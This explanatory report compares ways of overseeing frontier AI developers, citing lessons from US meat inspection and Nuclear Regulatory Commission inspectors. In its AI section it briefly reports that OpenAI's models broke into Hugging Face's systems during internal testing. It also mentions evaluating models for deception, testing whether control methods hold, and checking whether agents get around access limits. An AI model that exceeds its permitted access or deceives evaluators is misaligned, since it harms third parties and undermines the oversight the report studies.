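# How outside regulators and AI developers' own safety teams should divide responsibility

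## The choice between leading, embedding and relying on internal safety teams

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and design safeguards against them. Governments that want to limit these dangers have to decide how much of that work to leave to the companies. A regulator, a public body with legal power over a company, can do the checking itself, station its own people inside the company, or stay outside and examine whether the company's own process is sound. Governments faced the same choice long before AI and settled it differently for meat plants, nuclear plants, banks and aircraft makers.

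A developer's staff understand the model best, but they also gain from releasing it. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who build a model often test it too, and may unintentionally play down worrying results. Outsiders have less reason to overlook problems, but they depend on the company for nearly everything they see. How far a government can rely on a developer therefore depends a good deal on how the developer organises its internal checks.

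### What an internal safety function consists of

A developer's internal safety function consists of the teams, committees and auditors who assess and limit the risks of its AI models. Organisations usually structure such work using the "three lines" model, which spread through banking after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. IIA (2020) dropped the name "three lines of defense" and broadened the model's scope.

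The first line is the people who make the product, among whom a named person has to manage each of its risks. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, assigns that job at an AI company to research leads and product managers, under an executive such as the chief scientist. The second line is a separate risk and compliance staff, usually under a chief risk officer, who help the first line and also challenge it. The third line is internal audit, whose staff build nothing and manage no risks. They examine whether everyone else's risk management works and report directly to the board of directors rather than through the executives. The board needs them because most directors work part-time and otherwise hear only what the executives choose to tell them. In Schuett's description, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit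 tells it how reliable that account is. Anthropic also has a body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors.

Safety researchers do not fit easily into this scheme. Schuett observes that technical safety teams rarely see risk management as their job, and he advises companies against making them the second line. A developer can have a large and able safety team and still have nobody whose job is to challenge its executives. Some organisations deliberately combine the first two lines, but Chartered IIA's *Explained* notes that financial regulators insist on keeping them clearly separate.

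In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters said that their organisation followed the three lines of defence model, yet Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The little evidence that exists concerns only internal audit. In one survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics add that second-line staff are often too close to the profit-seekers and lack the skill to contradict them. When there are several layers of checking, the staff in each may also assume that another has caught the problem. Schuett still thinks the model is worth adopting, and says openly that he bases this view on its plausibility.

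### How developed these functions are

Many developers publish a safety framework, a statement of how they assess and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher gave the first scores on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The governance scores were as follows.

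| Developer | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
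| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Only Anthropic describes a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second, because the same person approves training and deployment decisions and oversees compliance with the policy. OpenAI's framework has no such officer, but a safety committee of its board can demand reports from the executives, and the board can reverse their decisions. Anthropic received a high mark for external audit, but the outside review it commits to, about once a year, covers only whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the procedures work. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators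 write up their findings without interference.

These scores are for documents, so a company with strict practices but a thin framework would score badly. Big technology companies do seem to have internal audit departments, as Schuett noted of Microsoft and of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent. Google DeepMind's 10% for internal audit therefore means that its framework gives auditors hardly any role in AI risk, not that it has no auditors. The scorers also work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, so they had a stake in G42's result, and G42 came second on governance. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, but the February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

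Even with those discounts, the gap is hard to dismiss. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks commonly have risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. An AI developer could appoint an auditor using existing methods, even if measuring the risk of a frontier model may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

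### Designs for internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas that auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, including whether its dangerous-capability tests measure what they should. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. The third is governance, meaning whether the right people take decisions with the right information. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and last longer, but they can miss technical problems. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched, which intruders exploited.

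Staffing involves a similar trade-off. Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A hired firm looks more independent, but the company has to share sensitive material with it, and the firm may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This fits the profession's guidance. The institute's latest statement on the three lines, which IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026) announced in July, stresses the chief auditor's coordinating role.

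Timing is a harder problem because auditors elsewhere normally review high-risk areas once a year, while developers release major AI models roughly every 110 days. Three newer models can come out before anyone revisits a finding. Gomez and colleagues propose supplementing the yearly audits with rapid reviews of six to eight weeks and automated monitoring.

An auditor's conclusions depend on what they are allowed to see. Policies and organisation charts show how a company intends to behave, but an auditor needs interviews and incident records to find out whether it does. Judging technical controls requires logs, test results and sometimes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would most want. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving access through monitored, time-limited sessions in a secure room, without handing over copies. Inspectors from outside the company face all of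 these problems too, usually more severely.

European rules already push in this direction. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk. These four duties correspond fairly closely to a board and three lines. The code lets each company choose who provides the assurance.

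However internal audit is designed, executives find informal ways to influence auditors who depend on them. Schuett, a strong advocate of internal audit, concludes that companies also need outside auditors and that governments will eventually have to regulate.

### Where outsiders sit and what power they hold

Where outside officials work is a separate question from what authority they have, though people often confuse the two. A resident inspector, a government official posted permanently at a company's site, may be free to attend any meeting and read any record but have no power to forbid anything. An official who never visits the company may be able to block a product from going on sale. Being on site gives an official information, but power over the company can come only from the law. Each is worth less without the other, because a company can easily ignore an inspector who has no power,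 and an official who has a veto but no presence on site has to decide from the file the company sends.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, as in the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI set up in late 2026. So far they have come from private organisations. They may see more than any civil servant does, but they lack a regulator's powers to compel the company to produce a document, fine it or forbid a release. They are there because the company agreed to have them, and it can decline to renew the arrangement. A government institute that tests models by agreement, without legal powers, is in much the same position.

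### One model release under three arrangements

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to release it in three weeks. In the company's own biology tests, the model came close to the threshold at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards.

If the regulator does the check, government scientists receive the model and run their own biology tests. The developer's results are useful background, but the model can't be released until the government reaches its finding. The people judging the model have no financial interest in its release, but the state has to pay for a laboratory that can keep up with the developer's. If the model later causes harm, the company can also say that the government passed it.

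If the regulator embeds an inspector in the company, the inspector will already have spent weeks reading the safety team's results. Suppose the inspector notices that the testers gave the model fewer attempts at each question than last time, asks why, and is told that the schedule was tight. The company still decides whether to release the model, so whether the inspector's concern changes anything depends on escalation, the agreed route for getting a serious finding to someone who can act on it.

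If the regulator reviews the company's process, no government official examines this model before release. Officials visited some months earlier and asked who sets the safety threshold, who may overrule the testers and whether the board hears about near misses. The company now follows its own procedure and keeps records for the next examination. This option costs the state least and leaves responsibility clearly with the developer, but a mistake in this particular release will be discovered only afterwards. A regulator that trusts the process enough can go further and delegate, authorising company employees to make findings on its behalf.

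Real regimes mix these arrangements, and so do the proposals for a public supervisor of AI, so a regime's label is a poor guide to how it works. It is more useful to ask who looks for hazards, who checks that work, who decides, who can stop the work, and who answers for failure. Deciding and stopping are separate powers, because a company may not need an official's approval to release a model, yet the official may still be able to order its withdrawal a week later.

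Under the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company's staff look for hazards and compile a report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and may do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders only conduct security audits and any other testing OpenAI judges necessary. The law determines who is accountable for failures. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

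### Capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. The cause can be material, since an inspector who hopes for a much better-paid job at the company has a reason not to offend it. It can also be cultural, even if nobody acts improperly. Officials who spend their days among capable, well-regarded engineers, and rely on them to explain the technology, can come to share the engineers' view of which risks are serious.

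Material and cultural capture are both easier where officials have wide discretion and work in confidence, because outsiders can't see which concerns they drop. Resident inspectors are the most exposed to cultural capture. A regulator that runs its own tests keeps more distance, but it may have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies, and many of its staff may expect to return to those companies. A private evaluator is exposed to material capture from the start if the developer pays its fee, and even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to get access again. Capture is difficult to prove in any single case, since a lenient official may have correctly judged that the risk was small.

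## Meat plants, where government inspectors do the checking themselves

Any US slaughterhouse that sells meat across state lines has government inspectors on its slaughter line. They examine every carcass, and the company cannot sell the meat without their mark. The inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Their authority comes from the Federal Meat Inspection Act, passed in the early twentieth century, and a similar act for poultry. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), the meat act requires inspectors to examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards, and to condemn anything unfit to eat.

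GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office, describes inspection on a typical chicken line. The line ran at 91 birds a minute, and three inspectors shared the work, so each had less than two seconds to check a bird's skin, body cavity and organs by sight, touch and smell. Pig lines had inspectors at three points, for the head, the organs and the finished carcass. FSIS limited line speeds to what its inspectors could handle.

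Under this system, the same official looks for the hazard, decides whether the product is fit to eat and can stop it on the spot. But companies come to rely on the official. In the 1990s, FSIS itself complained that plants had little incentive to remove bad carcasses before an inspector saw them. The examination was also poorly suited to the main danger, because inspectors can find tumours and parasites but can't see, feel or smell bacteria such as *Salmonella*.

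### The attempt to hand sorting to plant employees

In 1996 FSIS issued a rule requiring each plant to work out where contamination was likely and to control it there. It then wanted plants to take on more of the work of slaughter inspection too. In a pilot announced in 1997, plant employees would sort good carcasses from bad while one federal inspector watched them and another examined random samples of what they had passed. FSIS planned to hand over the work in stages, starting with defects that a worker could trim off and ending with every task on the line.

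The inspectors' union sued, along with several inspectors and a consumer group. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000). The dispute was over the meaning of "inspection", which the acts do not define. The government argued that an official inspects a carcass by watching a plant employee examine it. The judges replied that an undefined word keeps its ordinary meaning, and that for some ninety years everyone had understood "inspection" to mean examining the carcass with the senses. They said the acts require a critical appraisal, and a person can observe something without making one. They wrote that the government's logic would make umpires pitchers because they watch others throw. The inspectors in the pilot were "inspecting people not carcasses", although both acts leave the decision on whether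 meat is fit to federal inspectors.

Open Casebook, a teaching text on food law, questions the umpire comparison, noting that an inspector could surely watch her own staff test chickens and still be inspecting. It also asks whether proof that the new system was vastly safer would have mattered to the court. On the court's reasoning it would not have, because the judges were deciding what the acts allowed, not which system worked better. Aviation law does permit this kind of transfer, and aircraft makers' employees certify on the regulator's behalf.

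FSIS responded by putting a federal inspector back at the end of each poultry line, just before the chiller, and inspectors at three points on each pig line. Plant employees still did the sorting first. In *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002), the D.C. Circuit upheld this version because a federal inspector personally examined every carcass leaving the line. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the poultry inspectors saw only the backs of the birds and so missed most of the fecal contamination. The new inspections met the legal requirement but were much briefer than before. Some pilot plants later ran at up to 175 birds a minute, which left the one inspector about a third of a second for each bird.

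### What evaluators found when plants took over

To compare the two systems, FSIS hired a contractor whose veterinarians examined about 2,000 randomly chosen carcasses at each plant that had already passed inspection. They did this first while federal inspectors were sorting and again after plant employees took over. FSIS allowed no defects under its two safety standards, which covered infection and fecal contamination. It set its five quality standards, which covered faults such as bruises and feathers, at a level that twelve of the sixteen original chicken plants had achieved under federal sorting.

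Eleven chicken plants completed both phases, and none met all seven standards after the change, according to the contractor's figures. Most failed the standard for fecal contamination, but they had failed it under federal sorting too. Nine of the eleven met the existing *Salmonella* standard. Results were better in the data FSIS inspectors collected, where seven of ten plants met six of the seven standards. The number of federal inspectors on the slaughter floor fell from 259 to 202 across the chicken and pig plants in the pilot.

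GAO judged these results unreliable, mainly because the pilot had no control group. Many plants installed antimicrobial rinses after it began, so any improvement might have come from the rinses. The pilot also covered only 11 of 186 plants nationwide, all of them volunteers, while GAO estimated that a representative result would need about 125 chosen at random. The managers of two large plants offered to run half their lines under each system, which could have given a proper comparison. FSIS refused because it wanted each plant under a single system, and both plants withdrew. More than half of the inspectors and veterinarians GAO surveyed thought the new system was at least as good as the old one, though most inspectors at the pilot plants had received promotions.

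Australia tested a similar change more carefully, comparing three plants that made it with three that did not. It also required about 600 hours of training and an exam for the company employees who replaced inspectors, while FSIS required no training.

The evidence had not improved much twelve years later. GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) found that FSIS had evaluated the chicken pilot using data from two two-year periods, although the pilot had been running for more than a decade. FSIS never completed an evaluation of the turkey pilot, yet it cited both pilots to support a new rule for all poultry. It based its cost estimates for 335 chicken and turkey plants on 12 chicken plants' answers to a 2001 survey.

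A USDA official defends the pilot in Government Executive's *USDA* (2013), saying that fecal contamination appeared about half as often in pilot plants as elsewhere, that inspectors checked for it four times as often, and that the *Salmonella* rate was 20% lower. Those differences are large, but the pilot plants were volunteers, and from 2006 they also had to join a *Salmonella* control programme that was voluntary for other plants. The figures give no sign that plant sorting made chicken more dangerous, but they cannot show that it made chicken safer. FSIS, which ran the trial and wanted to expand the new system, passed up the comparison that could have answered that question.

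### The permanent rules and where they stand

FSIS made the new approach a permanent option for poultry in 2014 and for pigs in 2019. Under the pig rule, plant employees remove unfit animals before federal inspectors examine the live pigs. After slaughter, employees trim carcasses and identify defects before inspectors examine the carcasses. FSIS said that inspectors therefore see healthier animals. A federal court upheld this arrangement, according to Food Safety Magazine. The pig rule also ended *Salmonella* standards for whole carcasses and let plants choose their own microbial tests, changes that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) criticizes. The federation notes that *Yersinia*, a bacterium found almost exclusively in pork, causes nearly 117,000 illnesses a year in the United States.

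The 2019 rule also removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants that adopted the new system. A federal court in Minnesota struck down that part in 2021 because FSIS had asked for comments on worker safety and then ignored them. FSIS argued that it had no power over worker safety, which is the responsibility of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency that sets line speeds is therefore not responsible for the injuries that faster lines may cause.

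FSIS then gave six pig plants waivers to run at between 1,206 and 1,450 pigs an hour. It compared how often inspectors' checks found a violation at these plants and at large traditional ones. The first period below is before the court's order took effect, when the six plants had no speed limit, and the second is when they had waivers.

| Rule checked | Traditional plants, 2020–21 | Six fast plants, 2020–21 | Traditional plants, 2022–25 | Six fast plants, 2022–25 |
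|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.94% | 0.31% | 5.86% | 0.73% |
| Sanitation procedures | 0.83% | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.29% |
| Sanitation monitoring and correction | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Hazard plan verification | 1.20% | 0.58% | 1.79% | 0.12% |
| Hazard plan recordkeeping | 0.04% | 0.65% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Hazard plan monitoring and correction | 0.21% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

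The fast plants did better on most measures, and FSIS concludes that they kept their processes under control. But these six plants had chosen the new system and applied for the waivers, and violation rates measure what inspectors recorded rather than how clean the meat was. The *Salmonella* figures measure cleanliness more directly. On average, 1.63% of samples from the fast plants tested positive, close to the 1.66% that FSIS had estimated for the whole country in 2010–11. But the plants took these samples themselves, and the national figure is more than a decade old. FSIS had stopped its own *Salmonella* sampling of market pigs because it found so few positives.

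In February 2026 FSIS proposed removing the speed limit again for pig plants under the new system. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) also describes a proposal to allow 175 chickens a minute, up from a general limit of 140. FSIS had already let 20 former pilot plants run at 175 under waivers. Under both proposals, the inspector in charge could still slow the line. In a study of 574 workers at the six fast pig plants, higher speed raised the risk of muscle and joint injury at only one plant. Critics in Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reply that those plants were fully staffed and most plants are not. Unions have signalled they will sue if the pig rule becomes final, and FSIS does not appear to have finalised either proposal.

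A separate rule did take effect on July 20, 2026. Inspectors in all pig plants no longer routinely cut lymph nodes and feel organs, so inspection is now mainly visual, according to The National Provisioner's *FSIS final rule shifts swine post-mortem inspection to a primarily visual model* (2026). They may still do either when they think it necessary.

### What the government gains and what it pays

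The great advantage of this system is speed, because an inspector who sees a diseased carcass can keep it off the market without a hearing or the company's agreement. But Frontline's *Supreme Beef v. USDA* recounts a 2001 appeals ruling that USDA could not shut down a plant that had repeatedly failed *Salmonella* tests, even though its inspectors could reject individual carcasses with visible defects.

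Government inspection is expensive. FSIS received $715.5 million for 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and GAO counted about 3,400 inspectors on slaughter lines at the time. Plants cannot operate without inspectors, so the industry depends on the government's budget. When Congress cut off money for inspecting horses in the mid-2000s, horse slaughterers faced closure until FSIS created a programme that let them pay for inspection themselves (FSIS, 2025).

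A shortage of inspectors also strengthens the case for giving companies more of the work. Truthout's *Trump’s Biggest Inaugural Donor Won Policy Changes That May Be Harming Workers* reports that FSIS lost many staff in 2025 through buyouts and a hiring freeze. It adds that the USDA official in charge of food safety used to consult for large meat companies. That background raises concern about regulatory capture. The inspectors on the line, who might be expected to be the most exposed to capture, resisted the handover to companies through their union, although they also had jobs to protect.

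### How far the model fits AI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites meat production as one of the industries where outsiders already check companies on site. It would be easier to put inspectors inside AI companies than to have them work as meat inspectors do. A meat inspector knows what a diseased carcass looks like and can settle most cases in seconds. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to judge, among other things, whether a model behaves deceptively and whether today's methods of controlling models will work on more capable ones. Researchers still disagree about how to test for either. An official with the power to approve or reject a model would have to approve it on incomplete evidence or hold it back until the science improved.

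Contaminated meat mostly does harm after it leaves the plant, so checking it at the end of the line is early enough, but an AI model can also do harm while it is still inside the company. During internal testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An inspector who examined only finished models would have been too late to prevent this. Watching how a company uses its models every day is a much larger job than examining finished ones.

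The volume of work is less of an obstacle with AI than with meat. A single chicken line handles more than 43,000 birds in a shift, while a developer releases a few major models a year. The expense would be in hiring people who can judge the models. If the government did all the testing, developers might also put less effort into their own, as FSIS thought had happened in meat plants.

Anyone drafting an AI law can also learn from *Glickman*. The old acts required FSIS to use an examination that could not find the most important hazard, and a law that prescribed today's model tests could leave a regulator in the same position within a couple of years. But the wording of the acts also stopped FSIS from giving up the check entirely based on a poor trial. A legislature could get much of that protection by stating which official must make the final judgement and leaving the method open.

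Direct government checking looks most workable where success and failure are fairly easy to tell apart. One candidate from Charnock and colleagues' list is whether AI agents inside a company can get around the limits on what they may access. An official could try to break those limits and require the company to fix them if the attempt succeeded, though a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the limits were sound.

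## Nuclear plants, where inspectors are stationed but the operator stays responsible

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. The plant runs from day to day without needing these resident inspectors' approval, unlike a slaughterhouse, where an inspector has to pass every carcass. The company that operates the plant holds the licence and has the primary responsibility for safety, and the resident inspectors check how well it carries out that responsibility.

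### How the programme began

The NRC started posting inspectors near plants as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. The commissioners formally adopted the idea in 1977 and sent out twenty inspectors the next year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. The NRC wanted first-hand knowledge of the plants, independent checks of operators' work, and a faster response to accidents. In 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, some of them at fuel factories and construction sites.

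The NRC originally planned to put one inspector at each site, but its officials feared that someone working alone there could lose objectivity. They chose experienced people, limited how long each could stay, and had them talk often to supervisors in the regional office. They came to regard a second inspector as the best protection and made two the minimum. A resident inspector can now stay at one plant for no more than seven years and has to disclose any earlier relationship with people who work there. Most live nearby, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. These rules guard against friendship, but they do much less about a resident's dependence on the operator to explain what is going on inside the plant. That dependence mattered more in the programme's best-known failure.

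### What residents can see and what they can do about it

10 C.F.R. § 50.70 requires the operator to give the NRC a rent-free office on the site, private enough that nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. Employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

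Operators have sometimes read this rule narrowly. One told the NRC that an inspector who arrived outside working hours might have to wait for an escort, and that such a minor delay did not conflict with the regulations. Regional offices raised concerns, and the agency's lawyers issued guidance on what "unfettered" meant.

On an ordinary day, resident inspectors visit the control room, read its logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They also check whether the operator has fixed the problems it recorded. An inspector who finds something serious tells the operator first, then informs the NRC's regional office through inspection reports and daily conference calls. The regional office can send specialists.

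The NRC then grades the finding by its effect on safety: green for very low significance, then white, yellow and red as the significance rises. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that a green finding may bring no formal penalty, though the company still has to correct the fault. For more serious findings, the NRC can impose fines or issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes the licence. In its first 28 years it ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty.

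The operator keeps responsibility partly because inspectors can examine only a small part of what happens at a plant. A plant's staff write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention. Until the recent cuts, the NRC's routine inspections at a typical two-reactor site took about 2,000 hours a year, roughly what one full-time employee works. Inspectors therefore check a sample, choosing the equipment that matters most for safety. The operator also keeps responsibility because inspectors are not supposed to manage the plant. When GAO urged the NRC to look for early signs of decline in how companies run their plants, the agency replied that this would cross into management. An operator that took instructions from inspectors could also blame them when something went wrong.

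### What everyone knew at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid and eaten into the metal. The lid was more than six inches thick, but in that spot only a thin stainless steel lining remained. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. The NRC later estimated, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

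The corrosion had gone on for at least four years and left many signs. GAO's account shows that the resident inspectors and the operator, FirstEnergy, knew of most of them.

| Sign | Earlier | Before the discovery | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water leaking from an unknown source | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, even after a 1999 repair | The NRC did not press the matter because its limit was 1 gallon |
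| Boric acid in the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings from late 1998 to May 2001 | FirstEnergy made cleaning a routine task |
| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | New filters about once a month | Hundreds of blockages from 1998 to 2002, with rust particles in the filters | NRC reports in 1999 called this a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Rust-coloured acid on the lid itself | | Photographs from the 2000 refuelling shutdown | FirstEnergy planned to clean the lid but did not finish |

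NRC rules allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources but none through the reactor vessel. Because nobody knew where the water was coming from, everyone applied the looser rule.

A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the two residents. The resident did not remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them important, because he did not know what rust and boric acid on the lid could mean. The other resident said he would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting, and the company had recorded that it did. The residents had the same access as employees, and at least one may have seen the decisive evidence without knowing how to interpret it.

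Other people at the NRC might have understood, because some of the staff knew of laboratory tests showing that leaking boric acid could eat through about four inches of steel a year. But the agency had no routine way of passing on observations that seemed minor. The regional manager who supervised the inspection of the lid in 2000 did not know about the acid in the coolers and filters. The regional inspector who oversaw that work had not heard of the NRC's own warnings about boric acid. The region was also short of staff, and for a total of about 19 months between June 1997 and May 2000 it had no senior engineer assigned to the plant.

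FirstEnergy's good reputation made matters worse because it led the NRC to inspect the company less. The NRC rated it a good performer throughout and gave it only green marks from 2000. A reporting rule introduced that year required inspectors to leave out anything of minor significance, so they stopped reporting the leaks. GAO does not suggest that the resident inspectors had grown too friendly with the staff. Their trust in the operator to fix problems may have been a mild form of cultural capture, but ignorance and lack of time explain most of what happened.

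The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the operator FirstEnergy and the rest of the industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks at other plants. FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not connected the information it already had. In 1993 the agency had accepted the industry's assurance that routine checks would reveal acid damage long before it became dangerous, but it never verified how well plants carried out those checks.

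The company's failings were more deliberate. For over a decade it put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. In 2000 the restart schedule limited how much cleaning workers could do. Employees who reported a fault often had to fix it themselves, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. Any internal safety function can have the same weakness.

### The argument over when to shut down

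The NRC nearly shut the plant down before anyone found the hole. In August 2001, after another plant discovered dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the agency asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to force a shutdown, but the two sides agreed on mid-February.

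GAO found this decision hard to defend. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used its guidance on licence changes. Its staff initially concluded that the plant failed several of the safety tests in that guidance, and the agency never documented how the plant later came to pass them. The NRC estimated that the risk was above the level it normally accepted, and GAO's engineering consultants thought even that estimate was too low. The agency took more than a year to give its reasons. It bargained over the date even though it had the legal power that a private evaluator lacks.

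GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was enough. It also objected that GAO had overlooked how heavily the agency must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. The objection had some merit, since records at Davis-Besse described cleaning that had not happened. But this reliance is also the weak point of the arrangement, because an inspector who depends on the operator's account cannot easily tell when it is false.

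FirstEnergy bore most of the consequences. Nobody could argue that the inspectors had approved the lid, because that was never their job. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years, and the shutdown and repairs cost the company about $640 million. FirstEnergy replaced the plant's management and had to commission yearly outside reviews of its safety culture for five years. In 2006 it admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running, and it paid $28 million.

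### The industry's own inspectors

Plant operators also inspect one another. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body to which every US operator belongs. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff borrowed from other operators to each plant, and scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO does not make the scores public, but chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private meeting with their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the scores when it sets premiums. Each company has a strong reason to care about the others' safety, because one serious accident could turn the public against all of them.

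The NRC checks whether a plant meets the legal requirements, while INPO looks for excellence and examines the management and culture that the NRC considers largely the operator's business. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit training programmes. NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but the agency does not publish them.

Confidentiality encourages engineers to speak frankly to colleagues from other companies, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether a score was deserved or whether the company acted on it. INPO cannot close a plant, so its influence depends on its members' fear of their insurer, of each other and of the NRC. Its visits did not uncover the hole at Davis-Besse either.

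### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now making the largest reduction in inspections since it adopted its present system in 2000. Congress told it in 2024 to make oversight more efficient, and President Trump told it by executive order in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 inspectors began doing the minimum number of checks each procedure allows, instead of aiming for the average. The staff set out the remaining reductions in NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which compares yearly inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site.

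| Area of inspection | Hours before | Hours proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving, performance data and events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The commissioners approved the plan in March 2026 with some changes, listed in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They cut engineering inspections more than their staff had proposed. A 175-hour team inspection will take place every three years instead of annually, which reduces the average from 280 hours a year to about 58. The staff had also wanted to end regular visits by the team that checks whether operators find and fix their own faults. The commissioners kept these visits, but Obadina and Siwy's *Inspection Procedure Changes* explains that they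 will take place every three years, with two inspectors covering one topic instead of four inspectors covering four.

In April the NRC also roughly halved the resources for security inspections. By 2028 it will stop running the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will run the drills and the NRC will observe, much as meat inspectors began to watch slaughterhouse employees sort carcasses.

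The case for the cuts is that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and reactors now have about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s. These improvements are large, and the staff chose measures that depend little on an inspector's judgement. But the improvements occurred while inspectors worked about 2,000 hours a year, so they can't show what will happen at 1,245. The staff concede that they cannot calculate how many hours are enough. They also list drawbacks, including that smaller teams may miss hidden faults and that the NRC may take longer to notice when a plant is declining.

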